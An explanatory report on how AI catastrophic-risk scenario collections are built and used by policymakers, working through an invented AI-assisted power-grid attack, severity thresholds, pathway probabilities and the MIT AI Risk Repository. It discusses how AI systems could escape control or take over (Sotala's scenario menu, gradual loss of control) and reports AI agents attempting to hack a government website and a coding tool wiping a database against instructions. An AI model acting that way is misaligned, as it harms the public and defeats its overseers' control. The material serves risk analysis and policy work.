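# Collections of AI catastrophic-risk scenarios for policymakers: how they are made, kept current and used

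## What a collection of AI risk scenarios is and who publishes them

A collection of AI risk scenarios is an organised set of descriptions of how artificial intelligence could cause very large harm. Universities, think tanks, charities and governments publish these collections. The intended readers usually include policymakers, such as ministers' advisers, regulators and parliamentary staff, who have to make decisions about AI without having spent years studying it. Each description, called an entry, can be anything from a single line in a spreadsheet to several pages that follow a chain of events from beginning to end.

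Several everyday words have narrower meanings in this field, and publishers don't all use them the same way. One example, an attack on a power grid in which the attackers use AI to break in, is enough to show how the words differ.

### Risk, scenario, pathway, incident, hazard

In most of the databases, a risk is just the possibility of some kind of harm. For example, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative research group, has a one-sentence entry that begins "Using AI to develop cyber weapons" and goes on to list autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, then mass harm in general. The entry covers both the grid attack and an engineered pandemic, but it doesn't specify an attacker, a target or a number of victims.

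A scenario describes a possible course of events from a stated starting condition to a stated outcome. In a scenario about the grid, for example, an extremist group might download an AI model that is good at hacking and has had its safeguards removed. Five weeks later, in January, a region of four million people loses electricity for six days, and 200 of them die.

The pathway is the ordered series of causal steps between the download and the deaths, each of which must happen for the harm to follow. The model has to find a flaw in software that the grid operator uses. The group has to get from the operator's office computers into the systems that switch the power, and then cut the supply. The operator's engineers have to fail to restore power before hospital generators run out of fuel. If the engineers can restart the grid by hand within two hours, almost nobody dies, even though the group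 has done everything it planned. The pathway gives readers a reason to think about manual restart procedures that they wouldn't get from the one-line risk alone.

"AI incident" and "AI hazard" are terms for things that have already happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system has contributed to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. The January blackout would be an incident if it really occurred. If the operator's staff caught the intruders before the power went out, the intrusion would be a hazard.

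Some milder cases have actually happened. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a report by Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, that AI agents made crude and apparently failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. The episode is therefore a hazard at most, and only if attempts that crude could plausibly have led to harm, which is a matter of judgement.

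### Five kinds of resource

The simplest resource is a page or paper of worked examples. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, is a long one. It groups its material under malicious use, competitive races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. It also describes how small, concrete examples of each might escalate into catastrophe. The grid attack would fit under malicious use, perhaps as a blackout that spreads from one town to the whole country.

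Risk databases cover a broad range of risks. The best known is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Saeri, Graham and colleagues counted 1,725 risks in it, taken from 74 earlier frameworks, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a living database, meaning that its publisher commits to adding and revising entries after release. The compilers sort the entries into a taxonomy, a fixed set of classes. Most entries are risks in the narrow sense, without a course of events attached.

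Incident trackers record what has happened. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2018, added a record 253 incidents in 2024, as Cuthbertson reports in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts its total at more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm", which is broader than the OECD's definition of an incident. The first case listed is from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning computer mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not believe the warning. Nobody was hurt, so under the OECD's definitions this was a hazard, and the computer may not count as AI. Trackers provide good evidence about familiar harms but none about a catastrophe without precedent, and the grid attack would appear in one only after it had happened.

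Capability monitors measure what current AI models can do, which helps show whether a given step in a pathway is feasible yet. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, runs one called the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it tracks models from 15 leading developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The cyber results are the most relevant to the grid scenario, because they help show whether a model could find the flaw in the operator's software. RAND, a US research institute, has a narrower monitor for AI tools used in biology. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes it as a successor to an earlier index of the same tools.

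Government scenario sets start from the state of the world and work towards the harms. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), it covers the current capabilities of the most advanced AI, how they might develop, and the associated risks. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts. Its 2026 edition describes four possible courses for AI progress up to 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026): progress could level off near today's capabilities, slow down, continue steadily, or accelerate dramatically. These courses can serve as backgrounds for a scenario, but a planner who wants to know how the power grid would fare in each must add specific events,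 such as an attack or a blackout. Think tanks also publish sets of this type. The Centre for Future Generations states the technical, social and geopolitical assumptions behind its scenarios and explains why it finds each one plausible, so readers can dispute the assumptions one at a time.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Catastrophic harm is harm above a threshold that the collection itself sets, and the thresholds are very far apart.

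Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous group results between rounds. They asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 AI risks on a five-level scale: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The top level means, for example, more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the full scale, gives definitions for ten types of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. If a risk involves several types of harm, the highest level counts.

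A 2026 paper from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School, sets a much lower bar for major terrorist events that AI makes possible. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that such an event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. If the January blackout killed 200 people and cost $5 billion, it would exceed both thresholds.

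| | The blackout | Belfer Center threshold | MIT "severe" | MIT "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths |
| Money | $5 billion | More than $1 billion | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion and above |
| Infrastructure | One region without power for six days | No separate threshold | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse |

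The blackout exceeds the Belfer Center's threshold on both deaths and cost. On the MIT scale it is severe in every row, and it would need 20 times the cost or 5,000 times the deaths to reach the top level, catastrophic.

The difference is even larger for injuries. The Belfer Center counts an attack that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody as a major event. In the MIT scale's column for physical harm, severe injuries without loss of life are "minor", the second-lowest level. A wide enough power cut would raise the overall rating, though, through the infrastructure column.

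The MIT scale also has a gap between its monetary ranges for "severe", which stop at $10 billion, and those for "catastrophic", which begin at $100 billion. A blackout that cost $40 billion therefore has no level on money alone. An expert with such an event in mind would have had to round up or down, or rate it by another type of harm.

Dividing each money threshold by the matching number of people gives $100,000 per death on the MIT scale and $20 million per death or serious injury on the Belfer Center's. Neither group offers these figures as the price of a life, but they affect what "catastrophic" means. An attack on a rich country's grid could plausibly do $100 billion of damage while killing a few thousand people, which is a catastrophe on the MIT scale. A reader who takes "catastrophic" in the study's results to mean a million deaths may therefore be picturing the wrong event. Saeri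 and colleagues acknowledge much of this in a footnote, where they note that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, imagined different causal routes to the same threshold, or used anchors that aren't really equivalent across types of harm.

The two also differ in what they count. The Belfer Center's definition applies to a single attack. The MIT question was how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years. On one reading, twenty $5 billion blackouts between 2025 and 2030 would together count as $100 billion of harm.

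The two groups set their thresholds for different purposes, which is why 51 casualties can pass one and 900,000 can fall short of the other. The groups are not opposing camps, and Casper is also among the many co-authors of the MIT study. The Belfer Center group took its thresholds from the definitions of a critical incident or critical risk in certain laws on advanced AI, so an event that passes them is roughly one on which legislators have already seen a need to act. The MIT group needed a single scale that could cover both a privacy breach and a pandemic, and adapted one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, and from the researcher Simon Mylius. It helps to check each collection's threshold before comparing the two.

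### What policymakers lack, and AI Risk Explorer

A policymaker who wants to understand the grid attack has to search several sources. Reading every entry in the MIT repository at one a minute would take almost 29 hours, and the incidents and capability scores are on other websites. The sources also use different terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a regional power outage as an example of a "local" risk, at the small end of its range, while the collapse of a region's infrastructure is on the second-highest level of the MIT scale.

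One remedy is an explorer, a website that lets readers filter, compare and link the entries of one or more collections. The MIT group released one in April 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) explains that shared taxonomies now link its datasets, so a reader who picks a type of risk sees the matching risks, real incidents and governance documents side by side. This saves a good deal of searching, but it doesn't add the steps of a pathway when the entries leave them out.

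People who disagree about how dangerous AI is have asked for a closer look at the steps that could lead to catastrophe. Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a non-profit that works on global catastrophic risks, reviewed 36 studies of AI risk and reported, among other findings, that the potential pathways to an AI catastrophe need further study. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of technological apocalypse, questions the habit of summing up AI risk in one probability of doom. It also calls for a careful look at the actual pathways to catastrophe, partly because its writers expect the new risks to turn out much like old ones, with remedies more readily available than either side supposes.

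ORCG later planned its own resource, AI Risk Explorer. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $212,510 over two years to support it, and describes it as a website for curated information on AI risk scenarios. The site's stated aim is to improve AI policy decisions by giving policymakers and researchers accessible, high-quality information. The plan is for a curated selection rather than a database built for breadth. The three-sentence grant description leaves out how ORCG would select material, who would write the scenarios and what the threshold for inclusion would be.

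ORCG was itself quite new. JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, describe it as a "scientific diplomacy organization" that emerged in February 2023 to connect decision-makers with experts and draft proposals for managing global risks in Spanish-speaking countries. By the end of 2024 it had also helped draw up the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and worked on projects about pandemics and food supply after a sudden loss of sunlight. The foundation Good Ventures dates the award to October 2024 in its own record of the grant, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*. The grant comes to about $106,000 a year, which might pay for one or two people, and ends in October 2026 if its two years run from the award date.

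## Writing one scenario from first cause to final harm

Eight pieces of information let a policymaker check a scenario's chain of events and find places to break it. A writer might fill them in like this for the invented attack on a power grid.

| Field | What the writer records | The grid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | What is already true when events begin | Anyone can download AI models that are good at hacking |
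| Actor | Who sets events going, and why | An extremist group that wants a blackout |
| Capability required | What the AI has to be able to do | Find an unknown flaw in the grid operator's software |
| Steps | The events in order, each necessary for the harm | The group gets a model running without its safeguards, finds a flaw, reaches the control systems and cuts the power; engineers fail to restore it before hospital generators run out of fuel |
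| Harm | Who suffers what, with amounts | Four million people without power for six days, 200 deaths, $5 billion in damage |
| Evidence for each step | Why a reader should believe the step is possible | Test results for current models; restart times from past blackouts |
| Intervention points | Where somebody could stop the chain, and who | Developers before release, the software maker, the grid operator, the hospitals |
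| Date | When the writer last checked the evidence | October 2026 |

Not every scenario has an attacker, so the actor may be a company, an official or nobody in particular. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) avoids the common term "threat modelling" because it implies that someone is making a threat.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which is a useful check on the list. Threat covers the actor and the capability, and consequence covers the harm. The table has no row for vulnerability, the weakness that lets the attack through, so the writer has to name it in the step that depends on it. The grid attack needs two weaknesses: the flaw in the software and a connection between the operator's office computers and its control systems.

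*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways engineers find the steps. In a fault tree, the writer starts from the final failure and works back to every combination of causes that could produce it. In an event tree, the writer starts from the first event and follows the branches forward. Doing both is worthwhile, because a writer who works back from 200 deaths gets almost at once to the hospital generators, which a writer who starts with the hackers may never reach.

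### Three published forms

The shortest of the three is *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. It gives a few short examples, each with links to evidence, of risks from bad actors, from AI built into complex systems, and from AI that escapes control. It includes a warning that the examples are not a full list "or even the most likely risks", and it has no ratings, ordered steps or intervention points.

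The links are useful, but each tends to cover only one step. Under bioweapons, for example, Eisenpress describes an exercise in which researchers adapted a drug-discovery tool to look for poisons, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. This is evidence that AI can help with design, though of chemicals rather than germs. Somebody would still have to make and release one of the substances, and the example contains no evidence about either step. A separate evidence field for each step would have made the gap obvious.

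The same paragraph shows why the date matters. Eisenpress quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned the US Congress in July 2023 that in two to three years AI might be helping people with bad intentions to make biological weapons. The three years ended in July 2026, so a reader today should check the forecast against what has happened.

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, has much longer entries. Each contains a story, a discussion, and scores out of 10 for plausibility and severity, with reasons. In "Cascading Collapse", the story closest to the grid attack, a rogue state hires hackers to release a self-rewriting virus into an enemy's financial systems. Many of these systems run the same software, so the damage spreads within hours. Tens of millions of people lose access to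 their savings and records within days, and investigators eventually find that the virus also exploited a flaw in a widely used chip.

Martin gives this scenario 4 for plausibility and 4 for severity. The severity scale measures the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, so a collapse that might kill millions gets only a 4. On the MIT scale, more than a million deaths is the top level. The plausibility score assumes a world ten to twenty years ahead in which AI runs much of the economy. It isn't a percentage, and Martin warns in the same table that a 7 for another story, "Misaligned Metrics", doesn't mean it is more than 50% likely. Martin bases all the scores on "initial intuition and judgement".

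The reasons are more useful than the scores. "Cascading Collapse" gets a 4 for plausibility partly because it needs a society that is competent enough to automate nearly everything and careless enough to leave it all fragile. Martin then lists what the outcome would depend on, including backup systems and how far people still oversee the automated ones. These are effectively intervention points, but the form has no place to record them as such. Martin's recommendations are at the front of the report and apply to groups of scenarios.

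Chin concentrates on the mechanism and leaves out the story and the scores. The paper covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. For each risk, Chin names a source of harm, an event and a consequence, draws the pathway as a flowchart, and discusses where someone could intervene. Chin calls the source of harm the "hazard", whereas the OECD uses "AI hazard" to mean an event, so an unused hacking model on a server is a hazard by Chin's definition but not by the OECD's. Chin gives no probabilities and only one scenario per risk, and acknowledges both limitations.

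### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | The question behind it | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does somebody mean to cause harm? | Intentional, unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something people don't want, or fail at something they do want? | Competent, incompetent |
| Entity | Who or what does the harm? | Humans, AI, both together |
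| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent or from several interacting? | Single-agent, multi-agent |
| Linearity | Do causes follow one another in a line, or do they feed back and cascade? | Linear, non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved in the activity, or spread to outsiders? | Internalised, externalised |
| Order | Does the harm come directly from the AI, or from a reaction to an earlier effect? | First-order, second-order or beyond |

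The grid attack is intentional, competent and linear, and one group carries it out with one model. The last dimension is whether an effect is first-order or second-order. If AI causes mass unemployment and that brings down a government, the unemployment is a first-order effect and the government's fall is a second-order effect.

The dimensions are meant to identify measures that work for many scenarios. For instance, Chin matches intentional harm with checks on who buys access to a model, and non-linear harm with methods that analyse a whole system instead of its separate parts. A minister who finds the grid scenario far-fetched might still support customer checks, because they would also hinder other attackers.

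The classification is less reliable than the table suggests. Chin marks biological attacks as "internalised", although most victims of a released germ would have had nothing to do with making it. The detailed account of gradual loss of control classes competency and order as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Chin lists subjectivity among the paper's limitations. Anyone who wants to filter a collection by these dimensions would probably need written rules for borderline cases and a second person to apply them independently.

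### One pathway in full

Gradual loss of control is a good test of the method because it involves no malicious actor and no single moment of disaster. Chin adapts the pathway from an existing scenario in which AI slowly takes over the economy.

The scenario begins with AI systems that can do many kinds of work. Businesses adopt them widely because they are useful. The systems then displace people from jobs that pay enough to live on. Without wages, people can't afford what they need to survive. The final harm is that humans lose control over their own lives.

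Chin then looks for places to intervene. A developer could lower the risk of a cyber attack by reducing a model's hacking abilities before release. There are few such early interventions for gradual loss of control, because the capability that causes the trouble is the one people want. Most interventions therefore have to come later in the chain. Governments can manage how AI enters the economy and make sure people's basic needs are met when wages disappear.

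It's less clear that meeting those needs would prevent the final harm. In "Let them Eat Cake", one of Martin's stories, a large population lives on a basic income or poorly paid manual work. Democratic values weaken anyway, and some of the elite start to question the political rights of people who contribute nothing economically. If that is plausible, poverty isn't a necessary step in losing control, and a government could pay everyone a decent income and still end up with the outcome Chin describes. The pathway is useful partly because it is clear enough to challenge in this way.

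The evidence for this scenario is weaker than its logic. Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices fell and recovered within half an hour. The fall temporarily erased almost $1 trillion. Eisenpress cites the same event, without mentioning the recovery, to show that algorithms can act too fast for human oversight. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact badly after years of gradual adoption, but it provides no evidence about wages, basic needs or autonomy, on which most of the steps depend.

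A single chain of events may not be the right structure for every scenario. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Chin classes gradual loss of control as non-linear for similar reasons, but still describes the pathway as a linear sequence. Murray and colleagues break scenarios into steps and put a probability on each, but they don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour-market disruption.

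### Multiplying the steps

The multiplication is simple for an attack with clear steps. The numbers that follow are invented to show the method and are not estimates of the real risk to a power grid.

Suppose the chance that the group gets a capable model running without its safeguards is 0.5. If it does, the chance that it finds a usable flaw is 0.2. If it finds one, the chance that it reaches the control systems and cuts the power is 0.1. If the power goes out, the chance that engineers fail to restore it in time is 0.3. The chance of the whole sequence is

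0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003,

or three in a thousand.

Each number has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The 0.1 is the chance of cutting the power for a group that already has a working model and a flaw to exploit. The chance for an extremist group picked at random would be far lower, and using it would count the difficulties of the earlier steps twice.

Adding the detail that the blackout happens in January lowers the chance from 0.003 to 0.00025 (0.003 ÷ 12), if every month is equally likely. Any added detail that isn't certain makes a scenario less likely, although readers often find a more detailed story easier to believe. So a writer should have a reason for each detail. If the deaths depend on cold weather, the writer should specify winter. Specifying January instead would make the scenario a third as likely without giving a policymaker anything more to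 act on.

Splitting an event into smaller steps is different from adding a condition. The writer could split "reaches the control systems and cuts the power" into two steps with chances of 0.4 and 0.25, and the product would still be 0.1. But an expert who is unsure about ten small steps and cautiously puts 0.5 on each will arrive at about one in a thousand, mostly because someone split the event into ten steps.

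Small errors also multiply. If each of the four original numbers could be half or double the stated value, the result could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 4.8%. To account for this, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a most likely value. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of results instead of a single figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper on cyber attacks, calculates risk from four factors: the number of actors, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm it does. If three groups each attack twice a year, each attack has a 0.3% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $5 billion, the expected damage is 3 × 2 × 0.003 × $5 billion, or $90 million a year.

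AI could double that figure in at least three ways. It could make the flaw twice as easy to find, let each group attack four times a year, or help the groups hit a grid where the damage would be twice as great. The paper calls these efficacy, volume and target uplift. A scenario that follows one attack from start to finish usually captures only efficacy uplift.

### Many routes to disaster

Critics of AI risk scenarios have used this kind of multiplication to dismiss them. Their model is conjunctive, meaning that every step must happen. If an AI has to escape, then grow powerful, then avoid detection, and so on, the whole story starts to look very unlikely. Sotala (2016) replies in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that there are many pathways to catastrophe, any of which could be enough, so blocking one won't make people safe.

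If there are twenty independent routes to catastrophe, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of the others, and each has a 0.3% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.997 to the power of 20, or about 94.2%. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 5.8%, or roughly one in 17. Blocking one route completely would lower that chance only to about 5.5%.

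Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, shows where the routes might come from, but doesn't give numbers like these. Sotala agrees with critics that a single scenario has "burdensome details", and lists options under several headings instead. An AI might gain power through a sudden jump in ability, through skill in one dangerous field such as cyberwarfare, or through a slow transfer of responsibility from people. It might escape, its owners might release it for profit, or it might stay officially confined while nobody dares to ignore its advice. There might be one such AI or several. Choosing one option under each heading gives a scenario.

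In one of the resulting stories, "The wars of the desperate AIs", several AI systems that are not yet very powerful each attack early because a rival might otherwise take over first. Most would fail to take over, but they could do catastrophic damage before people contained them. Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe is ten million deaths.

The menu can make the number of routes to disaster look larger than it is. The main options combine into 48 scenarios, not counting one heading that is a sliding scale. These scenarios aren't independent, because nearly all of them require developers to build AI capable enough to run large parts of society or seriously harm it.

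How much this matters depends on what the routes share. In the table, each of the twenty routes stays at 0.003, and only the relationships between them change.

| How the twenty routes are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of them can ever happen | 6.0% | 0.06 |
| Independent | 5.8% | 0.06 |
| They share everything except the last step (0.3), which is independent for each | 1.0% | 0.06 |
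| They all happen or none does | 0.3% | 0.06 |

When the routes have most of their steps in common, the chance of any catastrophe is much lower than 5.8%. But the average number of catastrophes stays the same, so they come in clusters. If the three shared steps happen, about six of the twenty routes lead to disaster, possibly at the same time. A government that had planned for one emergency at a time would be badly unprepared. But the shared steps are much better targets for prevention, because halving the chance of one halves the chance of every route.

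One route can also make another more likely or more damaging. Sotala points out that a catastrophe short of ending civilisation could disrupt institutions and make the next failure worse. Events too small to be catastrophes could do the same, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. If a series of minor attacks left hospitals and grid operators so stretched that every route became twice as likely, the combined probability of twenty independent routes would rise from 5.8% to about 11%. Estimating each route separately, as if the rest of the world were working normally, would miss this increase.

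Writers can also create more routes just by dividing one up. Splitting the blackout scenario by month produces twelve scenarios, but their probabilities still add up to the original 0.003. A long list of scenarios is therefore weak evidence of high risk until someone has checked which entries really differ.

Actual disasters usually mix the two structures. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats both as simplifications and gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions are both true or if a third is true. In the grid attack, the group might get in through a software flaw or by bribing an employee, but either way the attack succeeds only if the engineers also fail. If a bribe has a 0.1 chance of working, independent of the flaw, the chance of getting in rises from 0.2 to 0.28 and the chance of the whole attack rises from 0.003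 to 0.0042. Fixing software flaws alone would then leave more of the risk than it would under the original four steps.

### How much detail to include

Policymakers need specific scenarios to act on, but specific scenarios are less likely than general ones. This problem came up in the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. Sotala wrote that regulation might help if many companies started to run their daily business with early forms of general AI, "but that's assuming a specific scenario", and that the rules would still have to get many nuances right.

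A scenario with too little detail hides the remedies. Murray and colleagues describe a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues with three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. That may be enough to rank risks roughly. But for the grid, the last factor would combine the software flaw, the path to the control systems and the restart, which different people are responsible for. A good rule is to split a step when different people could stop different parts of it.

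The most important steps in a scenario may be those that take attackers the most effort. In a study of AI-assisted cyber attacks that Murray and colleagues discuss, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for each one. Such steps are worth describing in detail, because a step that takes few resources was never much of an obstacle.

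A published scenario shouldn't teach anyone how to carry out the attack. The writer can usually avoid this by describing what the attackers achieve at each step but not how they do it. In Chin's biological pathway, for example, somebody uses an AI design tool to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and governments can respond by limiting the tool's capabilities or by preparing for a pandemic. Chin doesn't give instructions for any of these steps, and governments don't need them for either response. Eisenpress gives slightly more detail than necessary by briefly explaining how the researchers adapted the drug-discovery tool. The technique was already public, but policymakers have no use for it.

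The evidence field needs the most care, because proof that a step is possible can amount to instructions. For the grid attack, a writer could state that a test team reached an operator's control systems from its office computers, give the date, and name the agency that holds the full report. That is enough for a minister to order the operator to separate the two networks, and the entry doesn't have to name the operator or the software.

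## Gathering scenarios from the literature and sorting them

Many publications already describe ways AI could go badly wrong, so the compilers of a collection don't have to write every entry from scratch, but they must choose between breadth and depth. The MIT AI Risk Repository copies every risk found in each eligible document, usually a few words or a short paragraph, and now contains 1,725 risks. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, draws only 12 scenarios from 130 publications but estimates the monetary cost of the damage in each.

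### How MIT built a list of 1,725 risks

The first version of the Repository had 777 risks from 43 frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). A framework here is any document that sorts AI risks into classes. By March 2026, when the journal *Patterns* published Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), the Repository had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The original frameworks supplied about 18 risks each. If the compilers did not change those entries, the 31 newer frameworks supplied about 31 each, so a good part of the growth comes from the newer frameworks' longer lists of risks.

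The search began in April 2024 with Scopus, a database of academic research, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. The team looked for documents that contained a term for AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also found papers by following citations and asking experts, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

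Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision which records are likely to be relevant and moves those up the queue. They stopped once they had screened a minimum share of the records and the last 50 were all irrelevant, which left 9,343 unscreened. The team knew of four key papers that the search should find, but one was still several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two suggestions. An equally relevant paper that the team didn't know about could still be among the unscreened records.

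The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 of these came from the database search, and the rest came from citations and experts. Since then, people have recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 have qualified. The later growth therefore depends on which documents the project's contacts and website visitors know.

The rules for inclusion also affect what a policymaker can find. The compilers wanted broad frameworks, so they left out documents about a single sector, country or category of risk, along with anything not in English. They would have excluded a detailed study of AI-assisted attacks on power grids, although it would be more useful to an energy minister than most of the documents they included.

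Five researchers then recorded each risk's name, description and page number in a spreadsheet. They tried to keep the original wording so that readers could check entries against the source. Only one person extracted each risk and only one classified it, though the team discussed difficult cases. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people do each job independently would have reduced the chance of error.

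The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They picked an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the entries into it, and changed the classes to accommodate those that didn't fit. They repeated this until every relevant entry had a place. This is faster than creating classes from scratch, but the starting taxonomy influences how the compilers see the entries.

### Two ways to classify the same entry

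The team built two sets of classes because they found that some frameworks explain how a risk arises, others describe the resulting harm, and one set couldn't do both.

The causal taxonomy started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His scheme had eight pathways to dangerous AI, which combined two times, before or after deployment, with four causes: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently by the AI. Coders had trouble with "cause" because it also seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with a narrower question about who or what acts. The final version has three questions, which the team could answer for 1,480 of the 1,725 entries.

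| Question | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, humans 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| Intent: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Expected 35%, unexpected 35%, unclear 30% |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, both or unclear 25% |

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these figures to design measures, such as training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for risks that come from AI. The data don't support that use, because the coders recorded how each document presents a risk and deliberately avoided judging the real cause. For instance, they listed AI as the cause in 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination, even though people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. A regulator who took that figure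 literally might write a technical standard without addressing employers' hiring policies.

The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 list of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. None of the list's six areas was a good fit for AI systems that fail or pursue goals of their own, so the team added a seventh domain for these, which is now the largest.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents that mention it |
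|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

About one entry in eight doesn't fit either taxonomy. Some are too vague, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Others are just headings, such as "Governance - Regulation", which came from a document that never explained how regulation was a risk.

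### How much a single framework covers

The team used the 24 subdomains as a checklist to measure how much of the field each framework covers. The median framework covers 8 subdomains (33%), and the range is from 1 to 20 (83%). In the 2024 version, the average framework covered 34% and the most comprehensive about 70%, so the maximum has risen but typical coverage is about the same.

A policymaker who relies on one framework is therefore likely to miss most of the classes. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers 11 classes, and Chin's paper on six catastrophic risks covers 5. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

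A framework with low coverage can still be useful. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report on multi-agent risks covers only one subdomain because it is entirely about interacting AI systems, and it is an obvious starting point for understanding them. A subdomain also counts as covered whether a document gives it one sentence or fifty pages.

### The Loss of Control Playbook

The *Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of what people mean by "loss of control" over AI. Official definitions differ a good deal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this definition includes a case in which an AI coding tool wiped a company's database after someone had told it to change nothing. The definition in the International AI Safety Report requires "no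 clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the same case.

They looked at the scenarios that researchers describe, and applied three filters to the 130 works. A passage counted as a scenario if it described the events that led to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could bring it about. It counted as loss of control if it fitted at least one of the four definitions in the EU code, the International AI Safety Report, a US Senate bill, and a Singapore statement on research priorities. The first two filters left 40 scenarios. The third required an outcome concrete enough for someone to estimate its economic cost, and 12 scenarios passed.

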